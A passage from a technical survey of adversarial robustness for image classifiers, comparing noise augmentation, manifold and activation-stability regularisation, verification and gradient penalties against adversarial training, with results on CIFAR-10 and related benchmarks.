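With d = 3,072, random noise five times as long as the shortest attack succeeds at most about 3 times in 10²⁸ tries. At ten times the length, it succeeds at most about once in ten million tries. Random noise has a realistic chance of succeeding only when its length R approaches √d × r, in line with the square-root rule.

Another theorem places the two classes in overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between their centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. Suppose the data fill the balls uniformly, each centre is 0.1 from the boundary and the dimension d is 3,072. Then the bounds of Sutton and colleagues give an accuracy above 99.9999%, and at least that share of images has an adversarial example within 0.2. A random perturbation up to 0.2 long changes the classifier's label for fewer than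 one image in 40,000. Because the boundary is flat, the vulnerability comes from geometry and can arise without an unusually steep or irregular network.

Random tests miss the classifier's vulnerability because there is a gap between the data and the decision boundary. In a variant where the classes are two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, random noise causes errors at a steady rate however high the dimension. When the halves are moved slightly apart, random tests no longer find errors, but small adversarial perturbations can still cause them on most images.

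To see whether real networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then moved each image along the gradient of the loss to try to change its predicted label. This worked on about 90% of test images (all percentages here are medians over nine pairs of classes). They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. Noise up to twice as large as the successful attack caused at least one error on 0.17% of these images, noise up to five times as large on 2.57%, and noise up to ten times as large on 40.57%.

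The last figure agrees with the theory in direction but not in size. For a flat boundary at the measured distance, 2,000 draws at ten times the length should expose at most about 0.02% of images. The attack tried only one direction per image, so it probably overestimated the distance to the boundary in many cases. The boundary's curvature may also explain some of the difference. Even so, random testing missed most of the vulnerable images at ten times the length of a known attack.

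Sutton and colleagues also trained with noise. For telling aeroplanes from cars, the network trained without noise had 96.5% test accuracy and was vulnerable on 86.9% of the images it classified correctly. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 per colour value left these figures almost unchanged, at 96.4% and 85.6%. Noise of up to 0.5 reduced vulnerability to 74.4% but also lowered accuracy to 89.5%. For telling cars from birds, noise of up to 0.5 increased vulnerability from 86.1% to 98.3%.

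These percentages count any successful attack up to a Euclidean length of 5, ten times the common budget, so a modest gain in robustness might not change them. The average length of the successful attacks is more informative. For aeroplanes against cars, it was 1.25 without noise, 0.69 with the weaker noise and 1.01 with the stronger. The comparison is rough because the attack tries only one direction, but it shows no sign of a benefit from noise.

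### PRBench

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of noise training with adversarial training. Its benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 models, 7 datasets, 10 network architectures and 13 training methods. It measures clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, training time and probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction remains correct under random perturbations. It also measures how much robustness drops between training and test images.

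The table gives results for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give probabilistic robustness to uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) and 0.12 per colour value. The Carlini–Wagner attack optimises the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
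|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 41.79 | 33.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 50.86 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |

Training with uniform noise preserves almost all the clean accuracy but adds no measurable robustness to attacks. Zhang and colleagues also report near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack for the noise-based methods across their other datasets and architectures.

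The CVaR network has respectable accuracy under 10-step PGD, but its accuracy falls by 8 points with 20 steps and to zero under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack. The adversarially trained network loses about 2 points over the same three tests. CVaR training most likely made the cross-entropy gradients uninformative without moving the decision boundary far, which is a form of gradient masking. Testing only with 10-step PGD could have made CVaR look like a serious rival to adversarial training. CVaR training also took twice as long per epoch as PGD training because it needs several noisy copies of each image, so it lacks the usual speed advantage of noise methods.

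PGD training also scores highest of the four in the noise columns. Zhang and colleagues found the same with Gaussian and Laplace noise, even against networks trained on the same type of noise used in the test. They suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise.

The noise scores need a correction before they support that suggestion, because they count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The adversarially trained network has fewer of those. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough share of all test images:

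| Training | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| PGD | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% |

On this count, noise training is better for noise near the size used in training, and PGD training does as well only when the test noise is several times larger. Someone who expects sensor noise and no attacker therefore still has a reason to train on noise. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded misclassified images, and they criticise the code for *Probabilistically Robust Learning* for including them, because a network that is stable but wrong is not usefully robust. Excluding these images is reasonable for measuring stability, but a user cares about the share of all inputs that are classified correctly.

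In these results, robustness also carried over to test images better with noise training than with PGD training. Robustness to noise of size 0.03 was 4.8 points lower on test images than on training images for the network trained on uniform noise, and 11.4 points lower for the PGD-trained network.

PRBench also includes a hybrid method called AT-PR, which runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of errors. It reached 86.35% clean accuracy and 44.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, a slightly different balance from PGD training. Training took 160 seconds per epoch. Because AT-PR searches for attacks, its robustness is not evidence that training on random noise makes models robust.

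### Fixed noisy copies

Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) report a more favourable result in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*. They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with uniform noise of up to 16/255, and reused the same copies throughout training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a test budget of 8/255. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

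| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh uniform noise | 95.17 | 51.61 | 8.19 | 4.23 |
| Ten fixed copies, average of five runs | 91.56 | 64.09 | 46.41 | 40.76 |
| Ten fixed copies, best run | 91.77 | 66.75 | 55.51 | 51.92 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30 | 56.1 | 45.80 | 45.05 |

Of five runs, the one that does best under attack beats standard adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy, but the average run falls below adversarial training against 100-step PGD. The standard deviation across runs grows from under 3 points with FGSM to 11 points with 100-step PGD.

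Chernyak and colleagues tested with FGSM, PGD with up to 100 steps, and adversarial examples made on other networks. They did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free search. Between 20 and 100 PGD steps, accuracy fell by more than 5 points in the average run, compared with less than 1 point for the adversarially trained network, so the attack on the average run had not converged. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, accuracy settled at about 80% with twenty fixed copies.

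Their MNIST results show a clearer sign of misleading gradients, because two weaker attacks lowered accuracy more than a stronger one. With a budget of 0.3, the network had 99.49% accuracy both on clean images and under 100-step PGD, the standard attack. FGSM, which takes one step, lowered accuracy to 98.89%, and adversarial examples made on other networks lowered it to 98.40%.

Networks trained on fresh noise do much worse under PGD than those trained on fixed noise. Chernyak and colleagues aimed to minimise the average loss over the whole box around each image, using the noisy copies as a sample of it. Fresh noise samples that box far more thoroughly over hundreds of epochs, so it should do better if a low average loss were the source of the robustness. They suggest that fresh noise makes the training loss too variable, because no example is ever repeated. Another possibility is that a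 network can memorise a fixed set of copies and become extremely confident on them, which would shrink the loss gradients that PGD follows.

Neither explanation has been tested directly. PRBench did not include fixed copies, so its zeros for fresh noise do not show whether either is correct. The Carlini–Wagner attack that took the CVaR network from 33% to 0% would be a first test that needs little compute.

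## Keeping internal activations stable under random perturbation

Noise augmentation and stability training act only on a network's output. A trainer can also penalise the changes that noise causes in the network's internal activations. Jin and Rinard (2020) developed this idea in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. The first version, from March 2020, reported 70.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 56.8% for the best adversarially trained network in its comparison. In September 2020 Jin and Rinard revised the method, changed the paper's title and reported robust accuracy of about 40%.

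### Stability and accuracy as separate goals

Jin and Rinard use separate loss terms for the two parts of robustness, correctness on an image and stability around it. An ordinary loss on the clean image trains the network to predict the label, and penalties computed without the label discourage changes in the network's response to nearby images.

TRADES makes a similar split, but it runs PGD to find a nearby point where the output changes a lot. Jin and Rinard use random points instead. Since their penalties need no labels, one could in principle also apply them to unlabelled photographs.

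Stability and accuracy still conflict. A network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable, so the strength of the penalties determines how much accuracy is lost. In the September version, clean accuracy was 69.95%, compared with about 95% for ordinary training.

### From neighbouring images to pairs of corners

The output penalty comes from manifold regularisation, which Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006) introduced for learning from partly labelled data. It assumes that natural images fill only a thin surface M (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. A good function should change slowly along that surface wherever images are common, which suggests penalising

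∫_M ‖∇_M f(x)‖² dP(x)

Here ∇_M f is the slope of f along the surface and P is the distribution of images. Nobody knows M or P, so Belkin and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over pairs of training examples:

(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))², with for example Wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s)

The weights Wᵢⱼ define a graph in which nearby examples have strong links, and the sum is large when strongly linked examples get different outputs. (The matrix behind this sum is called the graph Laplacian.)

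For photographs the graph is nearly empty. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images typically lie about 19 apart in Euclidean distance. Even with a fairly wide kernel, say s = 12, their weight is around 10⁻¹³. The September version therefore adds noisy copies of each image to the graph. Opposite corners of the 8/255 box are only about 3.5 apart, which gives them a weight of about 0.4 under the same kernel. Links between copies of different images are negligible, so Jin and Rinard drop them and keep only the links between copies of the same image. With two copies per image, what remains is an average over N pairs instead of N²:

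(1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ⁺) − f(xᵢ⁻)‖²

Jin and Rinard sketch a proof that adding noisy copies doesn't change the limit of the graph penalty if the noise is small compared with the kernel's width √s. But the graph penalty approaches the slope penalty only as both s and the noise shrink to zero, and training at 8/255 is some way from that limit.

The manifold is also less important to the final method than its name suggests. Random pixel noise points in all 3,072 directions, almost all of which lead off the surface of natural images. The March version gave this as a reason to expect little from training on random points in the box. The September output penalty in effect penalises the slope in every pixel direction, by the same expansion that links noise to the gradient norm. This may not be a drawback, since an attacker's perturbations need not stay on the surface either.

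### Penalising units that switch

The other penalty uses the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation z, and outputs max(0, z). It is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for an input is the set of units that are on. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input, so its output changes in a simple, predictable way around an image whose entire neighbourhood shares one pattern.

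The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of units whose on/off state differs. It makes a poor training penalty, because a small change to the weights usually switches no unit and so leaves the count unchanged, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Jin and Rinard replace the count for each unit with a smooth version:

| tanh(α z(x⁺)) − tanh(α z(x⁻)) |

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is steep only near zero. A unit that is clearly on for one input and clearly off for the other adds almost 2 to the penalty, while a unit that stays far from zero on the same side for both adds almost nothing. A unit that stays on but close to zero still adds a noticeable amount, because a slightly different perturbation might switch it off. The constant α, set to 8, determines how close to zero a unit must be for this to happen.

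One training update works as follows:

1. For each image x, draw a random corner ρ in {±ε}^d, so that every colour value moves by exactly ε, up or down.
2. Run the network on x, on x⁺ = x + ρ and on x⁻ = x − ρ.
3. Compute the ordinary classification loss on x.
4. Add γ_I times the squared difference between the outputs for x⁺ and x⁻.
5. Add γ_H times the smooth activation penalty between x⁺ and x⁻, combined over all layers.
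6. Update the weights, with ordinary weight decay.

In the September version, ε grows from 2/255 to 8/255 between epochs 10 and 35 of 100, and both penalty strengths grow tenfold between epochs 20 and 80.

### A network with two units

Take an image with two pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.50), and a budget of ε = 0.10. The network has two ReLU units and one score:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.05

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.50

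s = max(0, z₂) − 3 · max(0, z₁)

A positive score is correct. At x both units are on, and s = 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

The box has four corners, which form two opposite pairs. Each training update draws one of them:

| Perturbation ρ | Input | z₁ | z₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.10, −0.10) | x⁺ = (0.60, 0.40) | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| | x⁻ = (0.40, 0.60) | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (+0.10, +0.10) | x⁺ = (0.60, 0.60) | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
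| | x⁻ = (0.40, 0.40) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With the upper pair, unit 1 switches. Its activation penalty is tanh(2.0) − tanh(−1.2), or about 1.80, and unit 2 contributes nothing. The output penalty is 0.75², or about 0.56. With the lower pair, no unit switches and the activation penalties total only 0.02, but the output still changes by 0.40, so the output penalty is 0.16.

Training could lower the activation penalty by changing the constant in z₁. If the constant goes from 0.05 to −0.25, unit 1 is off throughout the box. The score is then z₂, which stays between 0.30 and 0.70, so the image is robust. If the constant goes to +0.25 instead, unit 1 is on throughout the box. The activation penalty is the same as before, 0.62 for the upper pair. But the score now has slopes of −2 and 4, and an attack can move it by 0.60 instead of 0.20. Even if training adds a constant that restores the score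 to 0.35 at x, some corner of the box still has a score of −0.25.

So stable units do not make a network robust, because a linear function can be steep. The output penalty distinguishes the two solutions. Its average over the two pairs is 0.08 with unit 1 off and 0.80 with unit 1 on.

### What a pair of corners can and cannot reveal

The output penalty also misses some changes, because it compares the outputs at the two corners with each other but not with the output for the image between them. A V-shaped response that rises equally on both sides therefore incurs no penalty. In a ReLU network, this response requires at least one unit to switch between the corners, and the activation penalty detects that switch.

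If the activation patterns at x⁺ and x⁻ are identical, each first-layer unit keeps its sign along the whole line between them, so the first layer is linear on that line. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network is linear along it. If the outputs at the two ends are also equal, the network is constant along the line, including at x. Neither condition is enough alone, which fits Jin and Rinard's ablations. Robust accuracy was 20.11% with only the output penalty, 24.87% with only the activation penalty, and 40.54% with both.

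But comparing a pair of corners covers only the line between them. In the March version, Jin and Rinard justified sampling corners by noting that if all the corners of the box around an image agree, everything between them agrees as well. This is true when all the corners share one activation pattern, but a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, and each update compares only two.

The gap between random and worst-case directions also applies to single units. Suppose a unit has the same 3,072 equal weights as the earlier linear score, and a pre-activation of 0.5. The smooth penalty for a random corner is typically about 0.0004 out of a possible 2, so it has almost no effect on training, even though an attacker can easily switch the unit off.

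The gap between worst-case and random perturbations is smaller in the early layers of an image network. A typical first-layer filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, so the worst perturbation moves its output at most √27, or about five, times as far as a typical random one. For an output that depends on all 3,072 input values, the factor can be about 55. This may be why a penalty on internal activations adds to the benefit of a penalty on the output. The ablations cannot confirm this because they treat all layers together.

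### Results of the September version

Jin and Rinard trained a single ResNet-18 with this method and tested it under several threat models. AutoAttack+ is a version of AutoAttack that uses extra restarts and more compute.

| Test | Budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 69.95 |
| PGD, 20 steps and 10 restarts | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.54 |
| AutoAttack+ | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.90 |
| AutoAttack+ | ℓ2, 0.5 | 57.53 |
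| Wasserstein attack | 0.1 | 66.02 |

The network loses fewer than 4 points when AutoAttack+ replaces PGD, similar to the 3 points Mądry and colleagues' network lost when AutoAttack replaced the original PGD test. There is no sign of the large drop that would reveal gradient masking. AutoAttack+ includes a search that uses no gradients, which makes the result more credible. However, AutoAttack+ is not an adaptive attack, and Jin and Rinard ran the test themselves.

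Training without any search for attacks reached an accuracy of 36.90%, whereas plain noise augmentation in PRBench left the same type of network with 0.0% under AutoAttack. With the right penalty, random perturbations can therefore produce robustness to an attacker that searches. At the time, Jin and Rinard knew of only one other method that had reached a non-trivial robust accuracy by regularisation alone, from a paper by Pang and colleagues (2019). When Croce and Hein attacked two networks from that paper, robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00% on one and from 55.0% to 43.48% on the other.

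The comparison with adversarial training is less favourable. The *AutoAttack* list of test results, which accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, gives figures for three competing methods, including that of Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), which trains on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, and CURE, the curvature penalty discussed earlier.

| Training | Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Share of correct images that survive |
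|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard, September | ResNet-18 | 69.95 | 36.90 | 53% |
| One-step adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 83.34 | 43.21 | 52% |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 38.50 | 46% |
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 51% |

The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy. By this measure, Jin and Rinard's network is about as stable as the adversarially trained ones, but it is less accurate on clean images. The measure somewhat overstates its relative stability, because the 70% of images it classifies correctly are probably easier than the 83–87% the others classify correctly.

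Jin and Rinard's method also has no obvious computational advantage over one-step training, although they compare its 3 GPU-hours with the 80 hours of standard PGD training. A single attack step adds one forward and backward pass per update, while their penalties add two inputs per image, so the amount of computation is similar. The one-step method gives 13 points more clean accuracy and 6 points more robust accuracy on the same type of network.

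### Why 70% became 40%

Both the method and the attack changed between the March and September figures, so the drop was not due to a stronger attack alone.

| | March 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Output penalty compares | different images in the same batch | opposite corners around one image |
| Activation penalty compares | opposite corners around one image | opposite corners around one image |
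| Largest ε in training | 10/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD attack | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 20 steps, 10 restarts |
| Clean accuracy | 90.91% | 69.95% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 70.08% | 40.54% |

The September test used fewer steps, so its PGD attack was, if anything, weaker. The number of steps hardly mattered, though. Jin and Rinard's code repository, *adversarial regularization* (2020), includes a network trained with the March method that had an accuracy of 72.13% under 20-step PGD and 71.22% under 200-step PGD. The September network scored 40.54% under 20-step PGD with the same number of restarts, so the difference between the two PGD results must come from the networks.

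The March result was nevertheless wrong. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network released in the repository, its accuracy fell to 1.35%, compared with 90.84% on clean images. About 98% of the images that the network had still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 restarts had an adversarial example within the same perturbation budget.

PGD evidently failed to find adversarial examples that were there, but the published list gives only the combined AutoAttack result, so it is unclear which component found them. Extremely large class scores, which can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, are an unlikely explanation. The March output penalty pulled the outputs for different images towards each other:

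Σᵢⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

This tends to keep scores small. It closely resembles an earlier defence called logit pairing (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), one variant of which penalises differences between the scores of randomly paired clean images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists logit pairing among the defences whose claims typically did not hold up against stronger attacks, citing *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach et al., 2018). The most likely explanation for the March result is that the same kind of penalty produced a loss surface that misleads PGD.

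The March method also did not directly require the outputs around a single image to agree. Only its activation penalty compared nearby points, and a steep linear function satisfies that penalty. The September output penalty does require the outputs to agree. It is unclear whether this change caused the real robustness that followed, because Jin and Rinard also changed the penalty strengths, the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the growth of ε. Testing this would require an experiment that swapped only the output penalty and ran AutoAttack.

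The failure also casts doubt on a smaller March result, in which a network trained with the output penalty alone reached 22% under 200-step PGD. That penalty uses no perturbations and no ε, so the result would have been a rare case of no-knowledge robustness. But the network that fell to 1.35% was also trained with this penalty, so a PGD score is not good evidence of such robustness.

### The claim of wider coverage

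In the September version, Jin and Rinard claim more broadly that a single model resists ℓ2, ℓ∞ and Wasserstein attacks, although training used only corners of an ℓ∞ box. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, they compare their 57.53% with less than 5% for a baseline trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks. A gap of more than 50 points would be strong evidence that regularisation carries over to an unseen norm where adversarial training does not.

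The baseline is very doubtful. It comes from an early version of the paper by Maini and colleagues, who took it from a robustness curve that Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network. Maini and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on ℓ∞ perturbations alone and attacked it directly. Its accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 58.2% in the same early version and 57.3% in the final one.

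| | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ attacks (%) | ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard, September | 69.95 | 36.90 (at 8/255) | 57.53 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training (Maini and colleagues) | 83.3 | 50.7 (at 0.03) | 57.3 |

The advantage of more than 50 points disappears. Ordinary adversarial training against one norm gives the same accuracy against the other.

The two tests differ slightly. Maini and colleagues used 1,000 images and a collection of PGD and other attacks instead of AutoAttack, and their ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 is slightly below 8/255. For five CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, Croce and Hein found AutoAttack results between 0.1 and 3.9 points below the published ones. A similar correction to Maini and colleagues' result would put Jin and Rinard's network slightly ahead on ℓ2. Jin and Rinard's network also keeps a larger share of its correct answers under ℓ2 attack, 82%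 against 69%. It may therefore be slightly more stable, but its clean accuracy is 13 points lower.

The Wasserstein result is even weaker evidence about coverage. Under this attack, the accuracy of Jin and Rinard's network drops by only 4 points, from 69.95% to 66.02%. In their comparison, a network trained against Wasserstein attacks drops from 80.69% to 76%, and one trained for guaranteed robustness to ℓ∞ changes of just 2/255 drops from 66.33% to 61%. Since such different networks all lose about 4 to 5 points, the attack does not distinguish well between them. It may be mild at this budget.

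### Stable units and verified accuracy

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) had already penalised unstable units in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, but their aim was to train networks whose robustness a computer could prove.

An exact verifier has to consider every image in the box. It can replace any unit that stays on or stays off throughout the box with a linear function, but it has to consider both cases for a unit that might switch. With k such units there can be up to 2^k combinations, so the proof may take too long to finish. If no unit can switch, the network is linear in the box, and the verifier only has to check whether the margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

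Xiao and colleagues still used PGD to generate training perturbations. Jin and Rinard trained a similar small network with random corners and checked it with the same type of verifier, allowing 120 seconds per problem. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which had 128 units instead of the 100 that Xiao and colleagues used.

The verifier proved that predictions were correct and stable at 8/255 for 21.04% of test images, compared with 20.27% for Xiao and colleagues' network. Because the two architectures differ slightly, the 0.77-point difference is too small to show that either method is better. But at this scale, training without searching for attacks can match their verified accuracy.

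The 21.04% is the most secure result in Jin and Rinard's work because no later attack can lower it. However, the proof covers only ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and it does not cover the much larger ResNet-18. The small networks are also poor classifiers. Xiao and colleagues' network had 40.45% accuracy on clean inputs and 26.78% under PGD.

### Enlarging the linear region

Random corners are only a sample of the perturbations in the box, so a unit can incur no penalty during training and still switch under attack. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) avoids sampling by identifying a region around an input where the linear approximation provably holds, then training the network to enlarge that region.

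For a ReLU network, simple geometry gives such a region. While the activation pattern stays fixed, each pre-activation zᵢ is a linear function of the input with some gradient gᵢ. The nearest point at which unit i would switch lies at Euclidean distance

|zᵢ| / ‖gᵢ‖₂

and the smallest of these distances over all units is the radius of a ball in which the network is exactly linear. In the two-unit example, unit 1 has z₁ = 0.05 and gradient (1, −1), so its distance is about 0.035. Unit 2 is ten times as far from switching. Only the nearest unit matters for the radius, so training has to move unit 1. Changing its constant from 0.05 to −0.25 increases the radius to about 0.18.

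Each distance in this calculation is already measured in the worst direction for that unit, so there is no gap between random and worst directions. The calculation takes a lot of computation in a large network because every unit has its own gradient with respect to the input. Lee and colleagues introduce a relaxation to make training practical for residual and recurrent networks.

Lee and colleagues were mainly interested in explanations. People often use a network's derivatives to judge which parts of an input mattered for a prediction, and those explanations are unreliable if the derivatives change abruptly near that input. A larger linear region makes the derivatives steadier but not necessarily smaller, so robustness also requires a limit on the slope. In the two-unit network, constants of +0.25 and −0.25 give the same radius of 0.18, but an attack can move the score three times as far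 with +0.25.

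## Penalising the local Lipschitz constant through input gradients

Gradient penalties directly limit how fast a network's loss changes with the pixel values. For each training image, the trainer measures this slope and adds the measurement to the training loss. This requires no perturbed images, but the trainer must choose a norm for the slope, and the right choice depends on the attack.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

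Write L(x) for the loss on an image and gᵢ for its derivative with respect to the i-th colour value. A small perturbation δ changes the loss to approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂

This has the same form as the linear cat-and-dog score, with the local slope in place of the fixed weights. To first order, the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget therefore raises the loss by

ε (|g₁| + … + |g₃₀₇₂|) = ε ‖g‖₁

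With an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. In general, with an ℓp budget, the best perturbation raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant for ℓp changes is the largest ℓq gradient norm over the inputs considered. For a local constant, those are the inputs in the neighbourhood of the image. A gradient penalty measures the norm only at the training image.

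The choice of norm for the gradient penalty can matter a great deal. Suppose two images both have a loss gradient of Euclidean length 1. In the first, the gradient is nonzero at only one colour value, so its ℓ1 norm is also 1. In the second, it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, so its ℓ1 norm is about 55. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both images, although to first order an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 raises the loss by 0.03 on the first and by 1.74 on the second.

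Choosing the ℓ1 norm therefore uses some knowledge of the attack. The penalty's weight can also encode the attack budget ε, because adding ε‖g‖₁ to the loss gives a first-order estimate of the loss that adversarial training at ε would minimise. The penalty uses the same gradient as the one-step attack FGSM. Training with a gradient penalty is attack-free only in the sense that it does not search for perturbations and train on the perturbed inputs.

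*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives a version of the penalty without a fixed attack budget. The attacker may move the input any distance t, but its objective subtracts t²/(2c) from the increase in loss. To first order, this objective is t‖g‖ − t²/(2c), which is largest at t = c‖g‖, where it equals c‖g‖²/2. The penalty is therefore the squared gradient norm, scaled by c/2. The constant c still sets how far a typical attack goes, but the trainer can tune it as the penalty's strength.

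### What the first-order term leaves out

Finlay and Oberman also give a condition under which an image is safe. Let m be the margin, the correct class score minus the highest wrong one, and let ω(ε) be the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes within distance ε. No attack within the budget succeeds if

ε ‖∇m‖ + ω(ε) < m

with the gradient in the dual norm. Take an image with a margin of 2 and a gradient whose ℓ1 norm is 20. At 8/255 the first-order term is 0.63, so the image looks very safe. It is safe only if the curvature of the score adds less than 1.37 within the box.

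A gradient penalty reduces the first term, and ordinary training increases the margin. Neither directly limits ω. A curvature penalty does, and the best known is CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step h away:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is a direction based on the gradient. *The Dark Side* (2022) uses this formula to protect networks that detect manufacturing faults in chip layouts, and reports little loss of accuracy.

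A curvature penalty can discourage steep scores even when the score is linear, because it applies to the cross-entropy loss, which is a curved function of the score. With two classes and a linear score s, the curvature of the loss along the gradient is p(1 − p)‖∇s‖², where p is the probability of one class. Reducing this curvature therefore favours a smaller score gradient, except where the network is very confident and p(1 − p) is already close to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their results comparable to adversarial training, but under AutoAttack, CURE did several points worse than Mądry and colleagues' network.

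### Computing the penalty during training

Training changes the weights, so the trainer needs to know how the gradient norm depends on them. That means differentiating a quantity that is already a derivative. The standard technique is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Go backwards to the pixels to get the gradient g, keeping a record of this calculation.
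3. Compute the norm of g and add it to the loss.
4. Go backwards again to the weights, through both the original calculation and the recorded one.

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation by using a finite difference. They compute the gradient once, scale it to a unit vector d, and treat d as fixed. Then

‖g‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

The right-hand side contains only ordinary losses, so standard backpropagation is enough. For the ℓ1 norm, d is the sign of each gradient entry divided by √3072, and the constant factor can be included in the penalty strength. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

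Training on the approximation has the useful side effect of penalising ω somewhat, because the approximation's error depends on the curvature between x and x + hd. This penalty covers only a short distance, because Finlay and Oberman set h to 0.01, a fiftieth of the common ℓ2 budget.

### Finlay and Oberman's results

Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two attacks designed to get round misleading gradients, one of which uses no gradients. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

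| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weak | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, strong | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.1 |

The penalty produces robustness and halves the training time. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 points better, but the gap between the best networks of each kind is 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 also beats the strongly penalised one in all three accuracy columns, so the penalty's only remaining advantage is speed.

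They report that the strongly penalised network was more robust in the ℓ2 norm, needing an average perturbation of 0.81 to change its answer, compared with 0.74 for the adversarially trained network. But the penalty was matched to the ℓ2 norm, whereas the adversarially trained network had trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The penalised network was also 4 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

In 2019, Finlay and Oberman used finite differences to make gradient-penalised training practical on ImageNet. It took 34 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 for ordinary training. An ℓ2 penalty raised top-five accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 from 10% to 47%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4%. They did not train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet.

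### Penalising every class score

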